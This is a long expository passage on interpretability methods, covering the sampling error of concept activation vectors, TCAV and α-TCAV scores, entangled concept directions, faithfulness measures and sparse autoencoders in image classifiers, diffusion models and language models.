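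But she can learn the direction twice, from separate sets of examples. The errors in the two estimates are independent, so the cosine between the estimates is about cos² θ. In this example it would be 0.13 with 50 examples per group and 0.75 with 1,000. The square root of the measured cosine estimates the cosine between each learned direction and the one that unlimited examples of the same kind would give.

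The error matters more for steering than for measuring concept sensitivity. When she steers with the direction, a push of length 1 moves the activation only 0.36 along the concept, and most of the push goes in unrelated directions. A concept sensitivity is the direction's dot product with the gradient, so only the error along the gradient affects it. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.05 with the true concept direction. Before the vector is rescaled to length 1, the sensitivity is then 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 on average, with a standard error of √(2/50) = 0.2, so its sign would be wrong about 11 per cent of the time. This calculation does not depend on the number of dimensions, so a direction almost 70 degrees off can usually still give the right sign.

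### Why real activations can do better

Independent noise of equal size in every dimension is close to the worst case. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues derived the exact covariance of the difference of means as Σ₁/*n*₁ + Σ₂/*n*₂, where Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the activations vary within each group and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of examples. The term 2*d*/*n* in the cosine formula is a special case of a more general sum, in which each group's total variance is divided by its number of examples, so the number of dimensions matters only through its effect on total variance.

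Real activations tend to vary mostly along a limited number of directions. Suppose 100 of the 4,096 directions have a variance of 1 and the rest have 0.01. The total variance is then about 140 instead of 4,096, and with δ = 5 and 50 examples per group, the cosine rises from 0.36 to 0.90. The remaining error is more of a concern, however, because it lies mainly along the 100 directions where the activations vary most, which may represent things such as topic or sentence length.

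In terms of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) that Bhattarai and Alhanai used to predict steering, the cosine formula becomes

cos θ ≈ √( *n* · SNR / (1 + *n* · SNR) )

With 50 examples per group, an SNR of 0.1 gives a cosine of 0.91, and an SNR of 0.003 gives 0.36. This helps explain why SNR so closely tracked the match between learned and true directions in the artificial data.

There is some evidence that real directions need fewer examples than the worst case implies. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the direction from 150 pairs of examples usually had a cosine above 0.95 with the direction from 500 pairs. Equal noise in all of the model's 4,096 dimensions, with δ = 5, would give at most about 0.72. The smile direction that Haas and colleagues learned in h-space also needed far fewer examples than a smile direction in the random noise from which generation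 starts, which does vary equally in every dimension.

All these formulas assume independent examples. A hundred sentences that a language model wrote from five templates contain much less information than a hundred unrelated ones, so the formulas will make the resulting direction look more precise than it is.

### Room for many concepts

High dimension also has the advantage that two random directions are unlikely to nearly coincide, as they often do in a plane. In *d* dimensions, their cosine is typically about 1/√*d*. For 4,096 dimensions this is 0.016, which puts the angle within about one degree of perpendicular.

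A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Among 20,000 directions drawn at random, most likely no pair would have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1. If the limit on the cosine is raised to ±0.2, the number of directions could exceed a hundred quadrillion.

Superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions, is possible because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Suppose a model assigns each concept a random direction of length 1 and represents a text by adding up the directions of the concepts present. The dot product with one concept's direction is then 1 if that concept is present and 0 if it is absent, plus a small contribution from every other concept in the text. For *k* other concepts in *d* dimensions, the sum of these contributions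 has a standard deviation of about √(*k*/*d*). With *d* = 4,096, this is 0.11 for 50 other concepts, which is small enough to detect the concept easily. For 1,000 it is 0.49, which makes detection unreliable. Superposition therefore works only if few of the stored concepts are present at once.

High dimension also makes it easier for a concept to have a direction at all. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, object that training a classifier to separate categories does not require it to make concepts linearly separable. In their example, the activations of tigers, lions, cows and zebras form four clusters in a plane. Straight lines separate the categories, but if the tigers and zebras sit at opposite corners, no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. They propose concept activation regions, which replace the flat boundary with a curved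 one that can enclose several clusters.

The example depends on the centres of the four clusters lying in one plane. In three or more dimensions they need not, and then a flat boundary can separate any two clusters from the other two, provided the clusters are tight enough. High dimensionality therefore makes training accuracy worthless for sixty sentences, but it also makes it more likely that a real concept has a usable direction. Even so, Crabbé and van der Schaar report that curved boundaries described concepts substantially more accurately than flat ones in classifiers of digits, heartbeats and birds.

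Kim and colleagues called the high-dimensional state of a network "an aid, not an obstacle" when they introduced TCAV. They are right that high dimensionality leaves room for distinct concepts, but an analyst benefits only if she has enough examples to find the right direction.

### More random examples help, up to a point

The easiest way to get more examples is to add random ones, since only the concept examples need someone to choose them. Wenkmann and Garreau measure a CAV's variability by adding up the variances of its coordinates. They prove that, for logistic regression with a fixed set of concept examples, this total falls as 1/*N* as the number of random examples *N* grows, so ten times as many random examples give a tenth of the variance.

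The proof needs four assumptions. The random activations must surround the average concept activation and must not include extreme values too often. The fitted direction and a suitably scaled version of the offset must both converge as *N* grows. The researchers prove similar results for the difference of means and for support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier.

Their experiments broadly agree, but the method of learning the direction makes a large difference. They computed CAVs using *N* random examples, with *N* from 10 to 300, and fitted *a*/*N* + *b* to the variability. If variability were proportional to 1/*N*, it would fall 30-fold over this range. The table gives the fall that the fitted curves imply for ResNet-50.

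| Method | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 21-fold | 30-fold |
| Logistic regression | 7-fold | 8-fold |
| Support vector machine | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |

The original TCAV software uses a support vector machine by default. With this method, increasing the number of random examples from 10 to 300 hardly made the direction more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means for anyone who needs a stable direction.

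Even infinitely many random examples would not remove the noise due to the concept examples. *α-TCAV* by Schnoor and colleagues shows that as the number of random examples increases, the covariance of the difference of means approaches Σ₂/*n*₂, the part due to the concept examples. In the example with δ = 5 and equal noise in 4,096 dimensions, 50 concept examples and unlimited random ones give a cosine of 0.48 with the true direction, compared with 0.36 for 50 of each. The directions from repeated runs with the same 50 concept examples would then agree almost perfectly with each other but point about 60 degrees away from the true one.

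Two of the models that Wenkmann and Garreau tested can generate text. For SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small language model, they learned directions for positive, negative and neutral adjectives and applied them to film reviews. For LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about pictures, they used layers that process the picture and explained the similarity score between a picture and a caption. The directions became more stable at about the expected rate in both models, but neither experiment examined text that the model had written.

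### Stable directions, unstable scores

In most of these experiments, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off, even as the direction kept becoming more stable.

Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs with a sensitivity at or near zero. Suppose a zebra picture's true sensitivity is 0.02, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.5/√*N*. With 100 examples, the standard error is 0.05 and the sign is wrong about a third of the time. With 10,000 examples, it is 0.005 and the sign is almost always right. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative, however many examples there are. The errors also don't cancel out across pictures, because all the pictures share the same CAV and their signs can flip together.

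This matters more in some cases than in others. For logistic regression on the earlier layer of ResNet-50, the fitted curve levels off at a variance of 0.0013, so the score still varies by about 0.04 from run to run. In one layer of a text classifier based on BERT, an older language model, it still varies by about 0.15, enough to turn a score of 0.65 into 0.5.

Averaging the scores of *s* independent runs reduces the variance by a factor of *s*, so Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs of modest size instead of using them all in one.

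Schnoor and colleagues object that dividing the examples into batches makes each run's direction noisier, which moves the average score towards 0.5. Suppose a direction learned from all the examples gives a sensitivity two standard errors above zero, so that it has the right sign in about 98 per cent of repetitions. Dividing the examples into ten batches increases the standard error by a factor of √10, so each batch gives the right sign only 74 per cent of the time. The average score for this input is then about 0.74 instead of 0.98, which is more stable but understates the evidence.

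### Replacing the votes with probabilities

α-TCAV uses all the examples to learn one direction and replaces each yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1. For each input *i*, it divides the sensitivity *S*ᵢ by its standard error τᵢ, and then averages over the *m* inputs:

α-TCAV score = (1/*m*) Σ Φ(κ · *S*ᵢ/τᵢ), where τᵢ² = *g*ᵢᵀ Σ *g*ᵢ

Here *g*ᵢ is the gradient for input *i*, Σ is the covariance of the CAV, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1 that equals 0.5 at zero. The constant κ sets how steep the curve is, and a very large κ gives the ordinary TCAV score. An input whose gradient is zero counts as 0.5 instead of as negative.

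Suppose three zebra pictures have sensitivities of 3, 0.2 and 0.1 standard errors. All three are positive, so the TCAV score is 1. With κ = 1, α-TCAV converts the sensitivities to 0.999, 0.579 and 0.540 and averages them to get 0.71. If a new set of random pictures lowers all three sensitivities by 0.3 standard errors, the TCAV score drops from 1 to 0.33, while the α-TCAV score drops only from 0.71 to 0.63.

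Schnoor and colleagues propose two values for κ. With κ = 1, each input's number is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate. With κ = 1/√(*s* − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average of *s* separate runs. Its variance is never larger than that of the average, and is about a third smaller for a neutral concept.

These results assume that the estimated sensitivity is normally distributed around its true value and that its standard error is known. Normality is a reasonable assumption with many examples, but the analyst has to estimate the standard error from the same limited data. The probability interpretation also assumes that she considered every possible sensitivity equally likely before seeing the data.

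The experiments used photographs of birds and no generative models. A small non-linear network predicted the species from fixed ResNet-18 activations. The tests covered ten attributes and ten species, with directions learned from 40, 160 or 400 examples and each case repeated 250 times. Ordinary TCAV scores always varied the most, and scores from the version that imitates separate runs varied the least. The rankings of the concepts hardly changed, so the new scores mainly affect how certain a result looks.

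To judge accuracy, the researchers compared the signs with those from a reference CAV learned from other examples. They built this reference in two ways, one by pooling all the birds with and without an attribute, and the other by comparing birds only within the same species. The two references gave considerably different TCAV scores, and κ = 1 did best against the pooled reference but not against the within-species one. A better score can correct for having too few examples, but not for a correlation between attribute and species in those examples.

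α-TCAV also doesn't measure how strong an effect is. With κ = 1, the score depends on the sensitivity relative to its standard error, which shrinks as examples are added. A tiny but real effect therefore still approaches a score of 1. Nor does the instability disappear for an exactly neutral input. Its score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the number of examples. That reduces the variance from 1/4 to 1/12, but more data will not reduce it further.

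### When everything after the layer is linear

A TCAV score can also fail with a perfectly estimated direction. Suppose the number *m* that the analyst wants to explain is a linear function of the activation at the chosen layer:

*m*(*a*) = *g* · *a* + *c*

Every input then has the same sensitivity, *g* · *v*, as in the last hidden layer of a classifier. Even a random direction therefore scores 0 or 1, and a hundred inputs provide no more information than one.

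If *v* is the difference of means, the sensitivity is

*g* · (mean(concept) − mean(random)) = average *m* for the concept examples − average *m* for the random examples

For the zebra classifier's last hidden layer, the score therefore shows only whether pictures of striped things get a higher average zebra logit than random pictures. The analyst could have learned this by running the classifier on both sets of pictures, without a concept direction or any pictures of zebras.

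Language models have the same problem at the final activation, from which the model computes the logits. The log-odds of "she" over "he" are linear in that activation, so a "nursing" direction would score 0 or 1 on any set of prompts. With the log-probability of "she", the score can fall between 0 and 1, because the gradient depends on how likely the other words are in each context. Crabbé and van der Schaar define concept sensitivity with class probabilities, which also allows intermediate scores when there are three or more classes. With only two, the gradients for different inputs differ only in length, so the score is still 0 or 1.

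Moving to just before the final rescaling of the residual stream may not help much. In the simplest form of rescaling, which divides the activation by its length, the sign of the sensitivity is the sign of

cos(*g*, *v*) − cos(*g*, *a*) · cos(*a*, *v*)

Only the second term depends on the input. If its two cosines are 0.1 and 0.05, their product is 0.005, while even a random direction typically has a cosine of 0.016 with *g*. For most directions, the sum would therefore have the same sign for nearly every input. An analyst can check for this at any layer by comparing the gradients of different inputs. If they point in nearly the same direction, the score is in effect based on a single input.

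The original significance test does not catch the problem. It checks whether the average score over many runs differs from 0.5. If 50 random pictures are treated as a concept and kept fixed across runs, as real concept pictures are, their average logit will by chance be a little above or below that of other random pictures. If it is one standard error above, it will exceed the average of a new set of 50 in about 84 per cent of runs, and the average score will be 0.84. The average score of such a meaningless concept is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With 500 runs, a score is significant if it falls outside roughly 0.45 to 0.55, so about nine out of ten meaningless concepts would pass the test.

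The test fails because it redraws only the random pictures and ignores sampling error in the concept pictures. A sound comparison would build many mock concepts from random pictures, put each through the same procedure, and check whether the real concept's sensitivity is larger than nearly all of the mock ones. It would have to compare the sizes of the sensitivities rather than the scores, because about half the mock concepts would also have a positive sensitivity.

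## Does the direction capture the intended concept, and does the model use it?

More examples reduce the sampling error in a concept direction, but they can't correct a fault that all the examples share. Suppose an analyst learns a "nursing" direction as a difference of means. Women make up 90 per cent of the people in her nursing sentences and 50 per cent of those in her other sentences. If nursing and gender each shift the activations by a fixed vector, she gets

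*v* = *v*(nursing) + 0.4 *v*(woman)

A million sentences with the same proportions would give the same vector. If changing the subject from a man to a woman raises the log-odds of "she" over "he" by 5, the second term alone adds 2 to the sensitivity, even if nursing has no effect. The direction would pass a significance test, and steering with it would work.

Only one study of these faults examined language models. The rest of the evidence comes from image classifiers and similar networks, and it applies to generative models only where they share the cause of the fault.

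### Layers that disagree

Nicolson and colleagues asked whether CAVs from two layers of a network can stand for the same thing. If *f* is the part of the network between the layers, adding *v*₁ at the earlier layer should have the same effect as adding *v*₂ at the later one:

*f*(*a* + *v*₁) = *f*(*a*) + *v*₂ for every activation *a*

They prove that this is possible only if *f* is a linear function, possibly plus a function that repeats at intervals of *v*₁. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. In ResNet-50, even the best *v*₂ they found by direct search left an error. The error was larger for the ordinary "striped" CAV, and larger still for CAVs learned from random pictures.

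To test whether this affects TCAV scores, they built Elements, a dataset of simple coloured shapes where they choose the concepts that define each class. In one network, the concept "cross" seemed to raise the score for "solid red squares" at one layer and lower it at another. Linear classifiers detected shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, so their accuracy gave no reason to distrust either result.

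The layers usually agree. The researchers scored agreement from 0, when the layers split evenly, to 1, when they all point the same way. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ResNet-50. But 23 per cent of the concept–class pairs for Elements and 14 per cent for ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or less. A score of 0.5 means, for example, that six layers point one way and two point the other.

The proof does not depend on what the network outputs, so it also covers generators. ResNet-50's layers gave conflicting results even though its shortcuts carry an added vector forward to later layers, much as a transformer's residual stream does. The residual stream may therefore not prevent the problem in transformers. In a diffusion model, the problem also arises between denoising steps, because a whole pass through the U-Net separates one step's activations from the next step's.

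### Two concepts in one direction

Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements to study entanglement, where a direction for one concept also represents another. In the first version, colour and shape were independent. In the second, only triangles were red, but some triangles were other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shapes were. The "red" and "triangle" CAVs had no positive similarity in the first network and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for a single concept.

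The small similarity in the second network was enough to change the explanation. For the class "striped triangles", "red" now got a high TCAV score along with "striped" and "triangle". The researchers consider it unlikely that the network relied on redness, because it correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. Perfect accuracy shows that the network does not need red, but the evidence is not conclusive because red might still raise the logit a little, which is all a high TCAV score requires.

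Directions can also encode the absence of other concepts. Each shape in Elements has only one colour, so the "red" CAV pointed partly away from green and blue and represented "red, not green and not blue".

The cause here is an association in the model's own training data, and such associations are common in photographs and web text. The glasses direction that Haas and colleagues found in a face generator is probably an example, since it changed age more than glasses. The problem is easier to notice in a generator than in a classifier, because the analyst can look at the edited face instead of only a number.

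### Where the concept appears

A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, arranges each layer's activations in a grid over the picture, and a CAV has separate weights for each position on that grid. If the example pictures have stripes only on the left, the CAV can represent "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes".

Nicolson and colleagues tested this with classes that depend on position. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left scored high, while the CAV for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from random CAVs. They also mapped where the direction acts by measuring the length of the CAV's component at each grid position. With ordinary example images, single CAVs still favoured some regions by chance, and only the average over many runs was even across regions.

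H-space is also a grid, so it has the same weakness. A "hat" direction learned from aligned portraits would probably act mainly near the top of the picture and might fail for someone lying down. In a language model, a residual-stream vector belongs to one token and has no separate entries for other positions, so this cause is absent, though the vector can still contain information about position. In a preliminary test on a vision transformer, which also keeps a vector for each piece of its input, TCAV scores varied with location, but much less than in ResNet-50.

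### A plausible result that failed the checks

Nicolson and colleagues then tried TCAV on a realistic problem. They trained ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. For each feature they tested, such as irregular blood vessels, which dermatologists look for, they learned a CAV from 70 pictures. The CAV classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when the negative examples were random skin pictures. Accuracy rose to 60 to 75 per cent when the negatives were pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

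With the expert-labelled negatives, the directions for opposite features were often more similar to each other than to any other concept's direction. For example, the direction for "regular vascular structures" had zero or negative similarity with every other direction except the one for "irregular vascular structures". The TCAV scores still looked convincing, because irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect, and many scores agreed across layers.

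The researchers suspect the shared negatives. The two directions are roughly

μ(regular) − μ(absent) and μ(irregular) − μ(absent)

so both point away from the same place. If the three means were equally far apart, the two directions would have a cosine of 0.5 even if "regular" and "irregular" had nothing else in common. Each direction partly means "this lesion has visible vessels". Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can give meaningful scores.

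This problem does not depend on the type of model. BiasLens, the bias test for language models, contrasted sentences from GPT-4o with random web text, so its directions for "doctor", "male" and "female" may all include whatever distinguishes GPT-4o's prose from web text. Its bias score subtracts one similarity from another, which may cancel only part of this shared component.

### The same concept from different examples

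An analyst can also get different directions for the same concept by choosing a different collection of pictures. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues learned CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene classifier, once from the labelled photographs in ADE20k and once from those in Pascal. Both sets of CAVs ranked pictures well, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88. Yet the two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly below zero for "rock".

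Some of this may be sampling error, because the researchers included concepts that appear in little more than 1 per cent of the pictures. They suspect that differences between the collections matter more. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k pictures, so the scenes they appear in probably differ too.

Other concept-based methods also gave different explanations depending on the dataset. When the researchers fitted a weighted list of concepts to the model's predictions for "hockey arena", the ADE20k list began with grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while the Pascal list contained only plaything and road. A method that labels individual neurons gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels when the dataset changed.

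Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the model's training data. That is practical for a scene classifier, but a language model's training data may include recipes, legal contracts and computer code. No set of a few hundred sentences resembles all of it, so the analyst has to say which kind of text her direction is for.

They also question whether the model uses the concepts at all. Five concepts that one method used to explain "bathroom", including "toilet" and "bathtub", were all harder for a linear classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself. If the network recognises the room more reliably than its contents, it may not be inferring the room from them. This is a useful warning but not proof, because a network might miss small or half-hidden toilets in general and still rely on the obvious ones in bathroom pictures.

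### Examples made by image generators

Text-to-image models can produce example pictures for almost any concept, which would save analysts much of the work of collecting real ones. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested how well such pictures replace real ones. For each of 41 concepts, they generated 200 pictures with each of three text-to-image models. They then learned directions in four image classifiers from the real and the synthetic pictures.

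The average cosine similarity between real and synthetic directions was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. It depended heavily on the concept and the generator. For "chequered", it was 0.22 with Flux and 0.66 with Stable Diffusion.

The synthetic pictures were also less varied, and two halves of a synthetic set gave more similar directions than two equally large sets of real pictures did. Comparing the directions from two halves of the examples is a good test for sampling error, but here the less realistic pictures did better on it.

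To compare explanations, Astolfi and colleagues used Visual-TCAV, a variant that measures how much a concept contributes to a prediction instead of counting signs. Replacing real examples with synthetic ones changed a concept's importance by about 0.04 on average. Editing the concept out of the tested pictures lowered its importance by 0.031 on average when the direction came from real examples. The choice of examples therefore mattered about as much as whether the picture contained the concept, although the 0.031 figure averages increases and decreases that may partly cancel. When the direction came from synthetic examples, removing the concept lowered its importance by about half as much.

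When the model under study is an image generator, its own pictures are less of a mismatch because they come from the process the analyst wants to explain, but lack of variety is still a problem. If a generator draws nearly every doctor as a middle-aged man in a white coat, a "doctor" direction learned from its pictures will include the age, the gender and the coat.

### Directions that act and directions that stay the same

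Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether language models represent a task in the same way when its format changes. They studied four Llama and Qwen models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on seven relations between words, such as "is the opposite of". Each prompt showed a few examples of a relation and asked for another. The prompts were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (usually French) or multiple-choice questions in English.

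The researchers built two vectors for each relation by adding up the outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens. They chose the heads for the first vector, the function vector, by their effect on the answer. To measure this effect, they scrambled the examples in a prompt so that the relation disappeared, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. For the second, which they call a concept vector, they chose heads whose outputs were similar for prompts that shared a relation, even if the prompts had different formats. Unlike a CAV, neither vector comes from a contrast between examples with and without the concept.

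The top 20 heads by each of the two criteria had at most four in common in any model. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts, while concept vectors grouped mainly by relation.

The researchers tested both kinds of vector by steering on prompts that mixed examples of two tasks, such as giving opposites and translating into French. In one prompt, Llama 3.1 70B had to continue after "salty". Without steering, it gave the French translation a higher probability than "sweet", which got 2 per cent. The table shows the token whose probability each "opposite" vector raised most, in percentage points.

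| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple-choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Across the experiments, function vectors had a larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors worked more consistently when the formats differed. But concept vectors had hardly any effect on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains, whereas function vectors can make the model start the task.

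An analyst who chooses a direction for its effect on the output may therefore get one that also represents the format. If she chooses it for consistency across formats, it may contribute little to the model's normal answers. The study is direct evidence from generative models, including two with at least 70 billion parameters, that the representation of a concept can be largely separate from the mechanism that produces the behaviour. It covers only relations with short answers, so the degree of separation may be different for properties such as politeness.

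### How much of the output do the concepts account for?

Even if every direction captures its intended concept, a list of concepts may leave out most of what the model computes. To measure an explanation's faithfulness, researchers use a surrogate model to predict the original model's output from the explanation alone. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) argues that the usual surrogates are too powerful.

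One existing measure, from the method ICE, rebuilds the activation from the concept values and then runs the model's last layer on it. Another, from ConceptSHAP, trains a new network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activation. A person reading the explanation can't do either of these computations. Both measures also leave out the importance that the explanation assigns to each concept, and they check only one class per picture.

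Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, just adds up what the reader sees:

predicted logit for a class = Σ (importance of concept × amount of concept)

It then compares all the predicted logits and probabilities with the model's. The probability error ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

They tested the measures on three explanations of an image classifier. The first was perfect by construction, since it used the weights of the model's last layer. The second kept those directions but gave them random importances, and the third was entirely random. For the older measures, the table gives the share of images for which the stand-in chose the same class as the model.

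| Explanation | ICE measure, agreement | ConceptSHAP measure, agreement | SURF, probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 0.862 |
| Entirely random | 3.3% | 97.6% | 0.883 |

The ICE measure could not detect the random importances, and the ConceptSHAP measure gave the random explanation a much higher score than the perfect one. Random directions still carry information about the activation, and a large enough trained network can apparently recover the answer from that information.

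Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to test seven methods that find concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. Three of them predicted the model's class for more than 99 per cent of the pictures, but had probability errors of 0.195 to 0.426. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest error. SURF is arguably too strict about the scale of the logits. An explanation whose logits are all half the correct size will score badly because its probabilities will be too even.

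The researchers also reject tests that delete a concept and measure how much the output changes. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, and may produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes. This objection also applies to removing a concept direction from a language or diffusion model, and is a reason to compare the result with equally large random changes.

Flexible stand-ins would also exaggerate faithfulness in a generator. Checking only the top answer would be even less informative for a language model, which assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens. SURF works only where the output is a linear function of the activation. In a language model, it can therefore be applied to the logits at the last layer, but not to earlier layers or finished texts.

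It is still easy to ask what share of a single next-word prediction a concept accounts for. In the earlier nursing example, the concept contributed an estimated 0.45 to the log-odds of "she" over "he". If those log-odds were 3 higher than for the neutral prompt, nursing would account for 15 per cent of the difference. A TCAV score does not provide a total from which to calculate such a share.

An explanation that uses more concepts can account for more of the model's output, but is harder to use. In a study of 125 people by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants recognised 72 per cent of the concepts in a picture when the explanation used 8 concepts and 57 per cent when it used 32. With 8 concepts, they predicted the model's output correctly 65 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 60 per cent with example pictures instead.

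### What the repairs fix

Negative examples that match the positive ones on other features help keep those features out of the direction. If the nursing sentences and the others mention the same number of women, the 0.4 in the opening example becomes zero. In the melanoma case, contrasting irregular vessels directly with regular ones would remove the part of the direction that means "has visible vessels". However, the analyst can match only the features she thinks of, and balancing them is not always enough. For example, if she learns a direction from equal numbers of open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, and the model uses perpendicular directions of equal length for the two formats, she gets their average, which lies 45 degrees from both.

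Checking several layers can reveal that a result depends on an arbitrary choice of layer, but not that the examples are bad, because every layer receives the same examples. The melanoma scores could therefore agree with each other and still mean little.

Unrelated variation, such as brightness, can skew the direction that a linear classifier learns. Pahde and colleagues propose pattern-based concept activation vectors (CAVs), which avoid this problem. With two groups of examples, a pattern-based CAV points along the difference between the group means, so if the nursing sentences mention women more often than the comparison sentences do, the CAV will still pick up gender.

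Concept activation regions help when a concept occupies several clusters, so they might suit the language-model concepts whose direction changes from question to question. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the TCAV score with a TCAR score, the share of a class's examples whose activations fall inside the concept's region. In classifiers of digits, heartbeats and birds, they compared both scores with the share of examples that people had labelled as having the concept. TCAR's correlations with that share were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86, while TCAV's were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52.

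This comparison favours TCAR by design, because TCAR estimates how often the concept is present, while TCAV estimates whether more of it would raise the output. Since the TCAR formula does not contain the output, a network that recognised striped animals perfectly but ignored stripes when classifying zebras would still have a TCAR score near 1 for "striped".

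## Do automatically discovered concepts work better than user-defined ones?

TCAV can test only the concepts that an analyst has thought of and collected examples for. If an image generator tends to leave bird feeders out of its pictures, an auditor who tests only directions for gender and age will miss it. Automatic methods search the activations for recurring patterns, which are named afterwards.

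The most common automatic method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which BiasLens used to compare steered activations. Researchers have also trained SAEs on large image generators and language models, including closed models such as Claude 3 Sonnet.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds candidates

An SAE takes an activation *x* from a network whose weights stay fixed. Its encoder computes a score for every item in a dictionary, which usually has many more items than the activation has dimensions. It sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few items that remain:

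*z* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*

Here *z*ᵢ is the amount of item *i*, *d*ᵢ is its vector in latent space, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and σ sets low scores to zero. Some SAEs learn a threshold for each item. Others, called TopK, keep only the *k* highest scores.

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together over millions of activations. For SAEs with thresholds, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity to minimise as

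loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · (number of active items)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty of λ for each item used. TopK needs no penalty because it fixes the number of items used.

Suppose an activation has two dimensions, one for nursing and one for women, and a sentence about a female nurse gives *x* = (3.1, 3.9). The dictionary has three items with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and λ is 0.1. The first two items, in amounts of 3.1 and 3.9, rebuild the activation exactly, so the loss is 0 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The third item alone, in an amount of 4.98, gives (2.99, 3.98), with a squared error of about 0.02, so the loss is about 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12. Training therefore favours the single item, which a person might name "female nurse".

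Every *d*ᵢ is a concept direction, so an analyst can put it into the sensitivity formula in place of a CAV. The SAE also supplies something a CAV does not, which is the amount of the item in a given activation. If *m* is the number she wants to explain, the first-order contribution of item *i* is

*z*ᵢ · (∇*m* · *d*ᵢ)

An amount of zero is the natural baseline, so she does not have to choose a neutral prompt for comparison, unlike in the earlier nursing example.

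### Naming the items

A trained SAE produces features that are numbered but not named. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most and ask a person or a language model what these inputs have in common. They can then check the name by having a second model use it to predict which other inputs activate the feature.

The strongest examples may not represent the rest. An item whose top 20 pictures all show red sports cars may also respond, though more weakly, to anything red, and the name "sports car" would then be wrong for most of the pictures the item responds to. The name can also depend on the data used to choose it. Jørgensen and Hansen cite earlier work on BERT in which a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the set of texts researchers used to interpret it.

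An accurate description of what activates an item may still describe its effect poorly. The encoder determines when the item is active, while the decoder vector *d*ᵢ determines what adding it changes, and training does not force the two to match a single human concept. For example, an item that activates on medical questions could, when added, make a model more cautious without making it write about medicine.

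### Dictionaries for diffusion transformers

*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, a 12-billion-parameter diffusion transformer. Such models have no h-space, so the researchers used the residual stream, mostly at a layer about halfway through the network. Their main dictionary had 64,000 items, with up to 64 active at each position in the image.

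At first, more than 99 per cent of the items were dead, meaning they almost never became active. Most of the variance in FLUX's residual stream lies along a few dozen directions, so an SAE can reduce its error a lot by describing only those. Rescaling the activations so that they varied equally in every direction brought the share of dead items below 30 per cent.

To name the items, the researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash pictures with the active regions marked in blue. The same model then judged whether each name fitted individual pictures. SAE items generally scored higher than the network's own neurons, though a few neurons scored extremely well. SAE items also scored about as well as items from ITDA, a method that builds its dictionary from actual activations. But the automatic score did not reflect a difference the researchers saw when they looked at the items themselves. The ITDA items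 mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, and the SAE items for objects such as hats and faces.

Shabalin and colleagues found that adding an item's vector to part of a picture often had the effect the item's name suggested, but only when the prompt was already related to it. For example, an "anime style" item changed the result for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". They report only examples, without a success rate.

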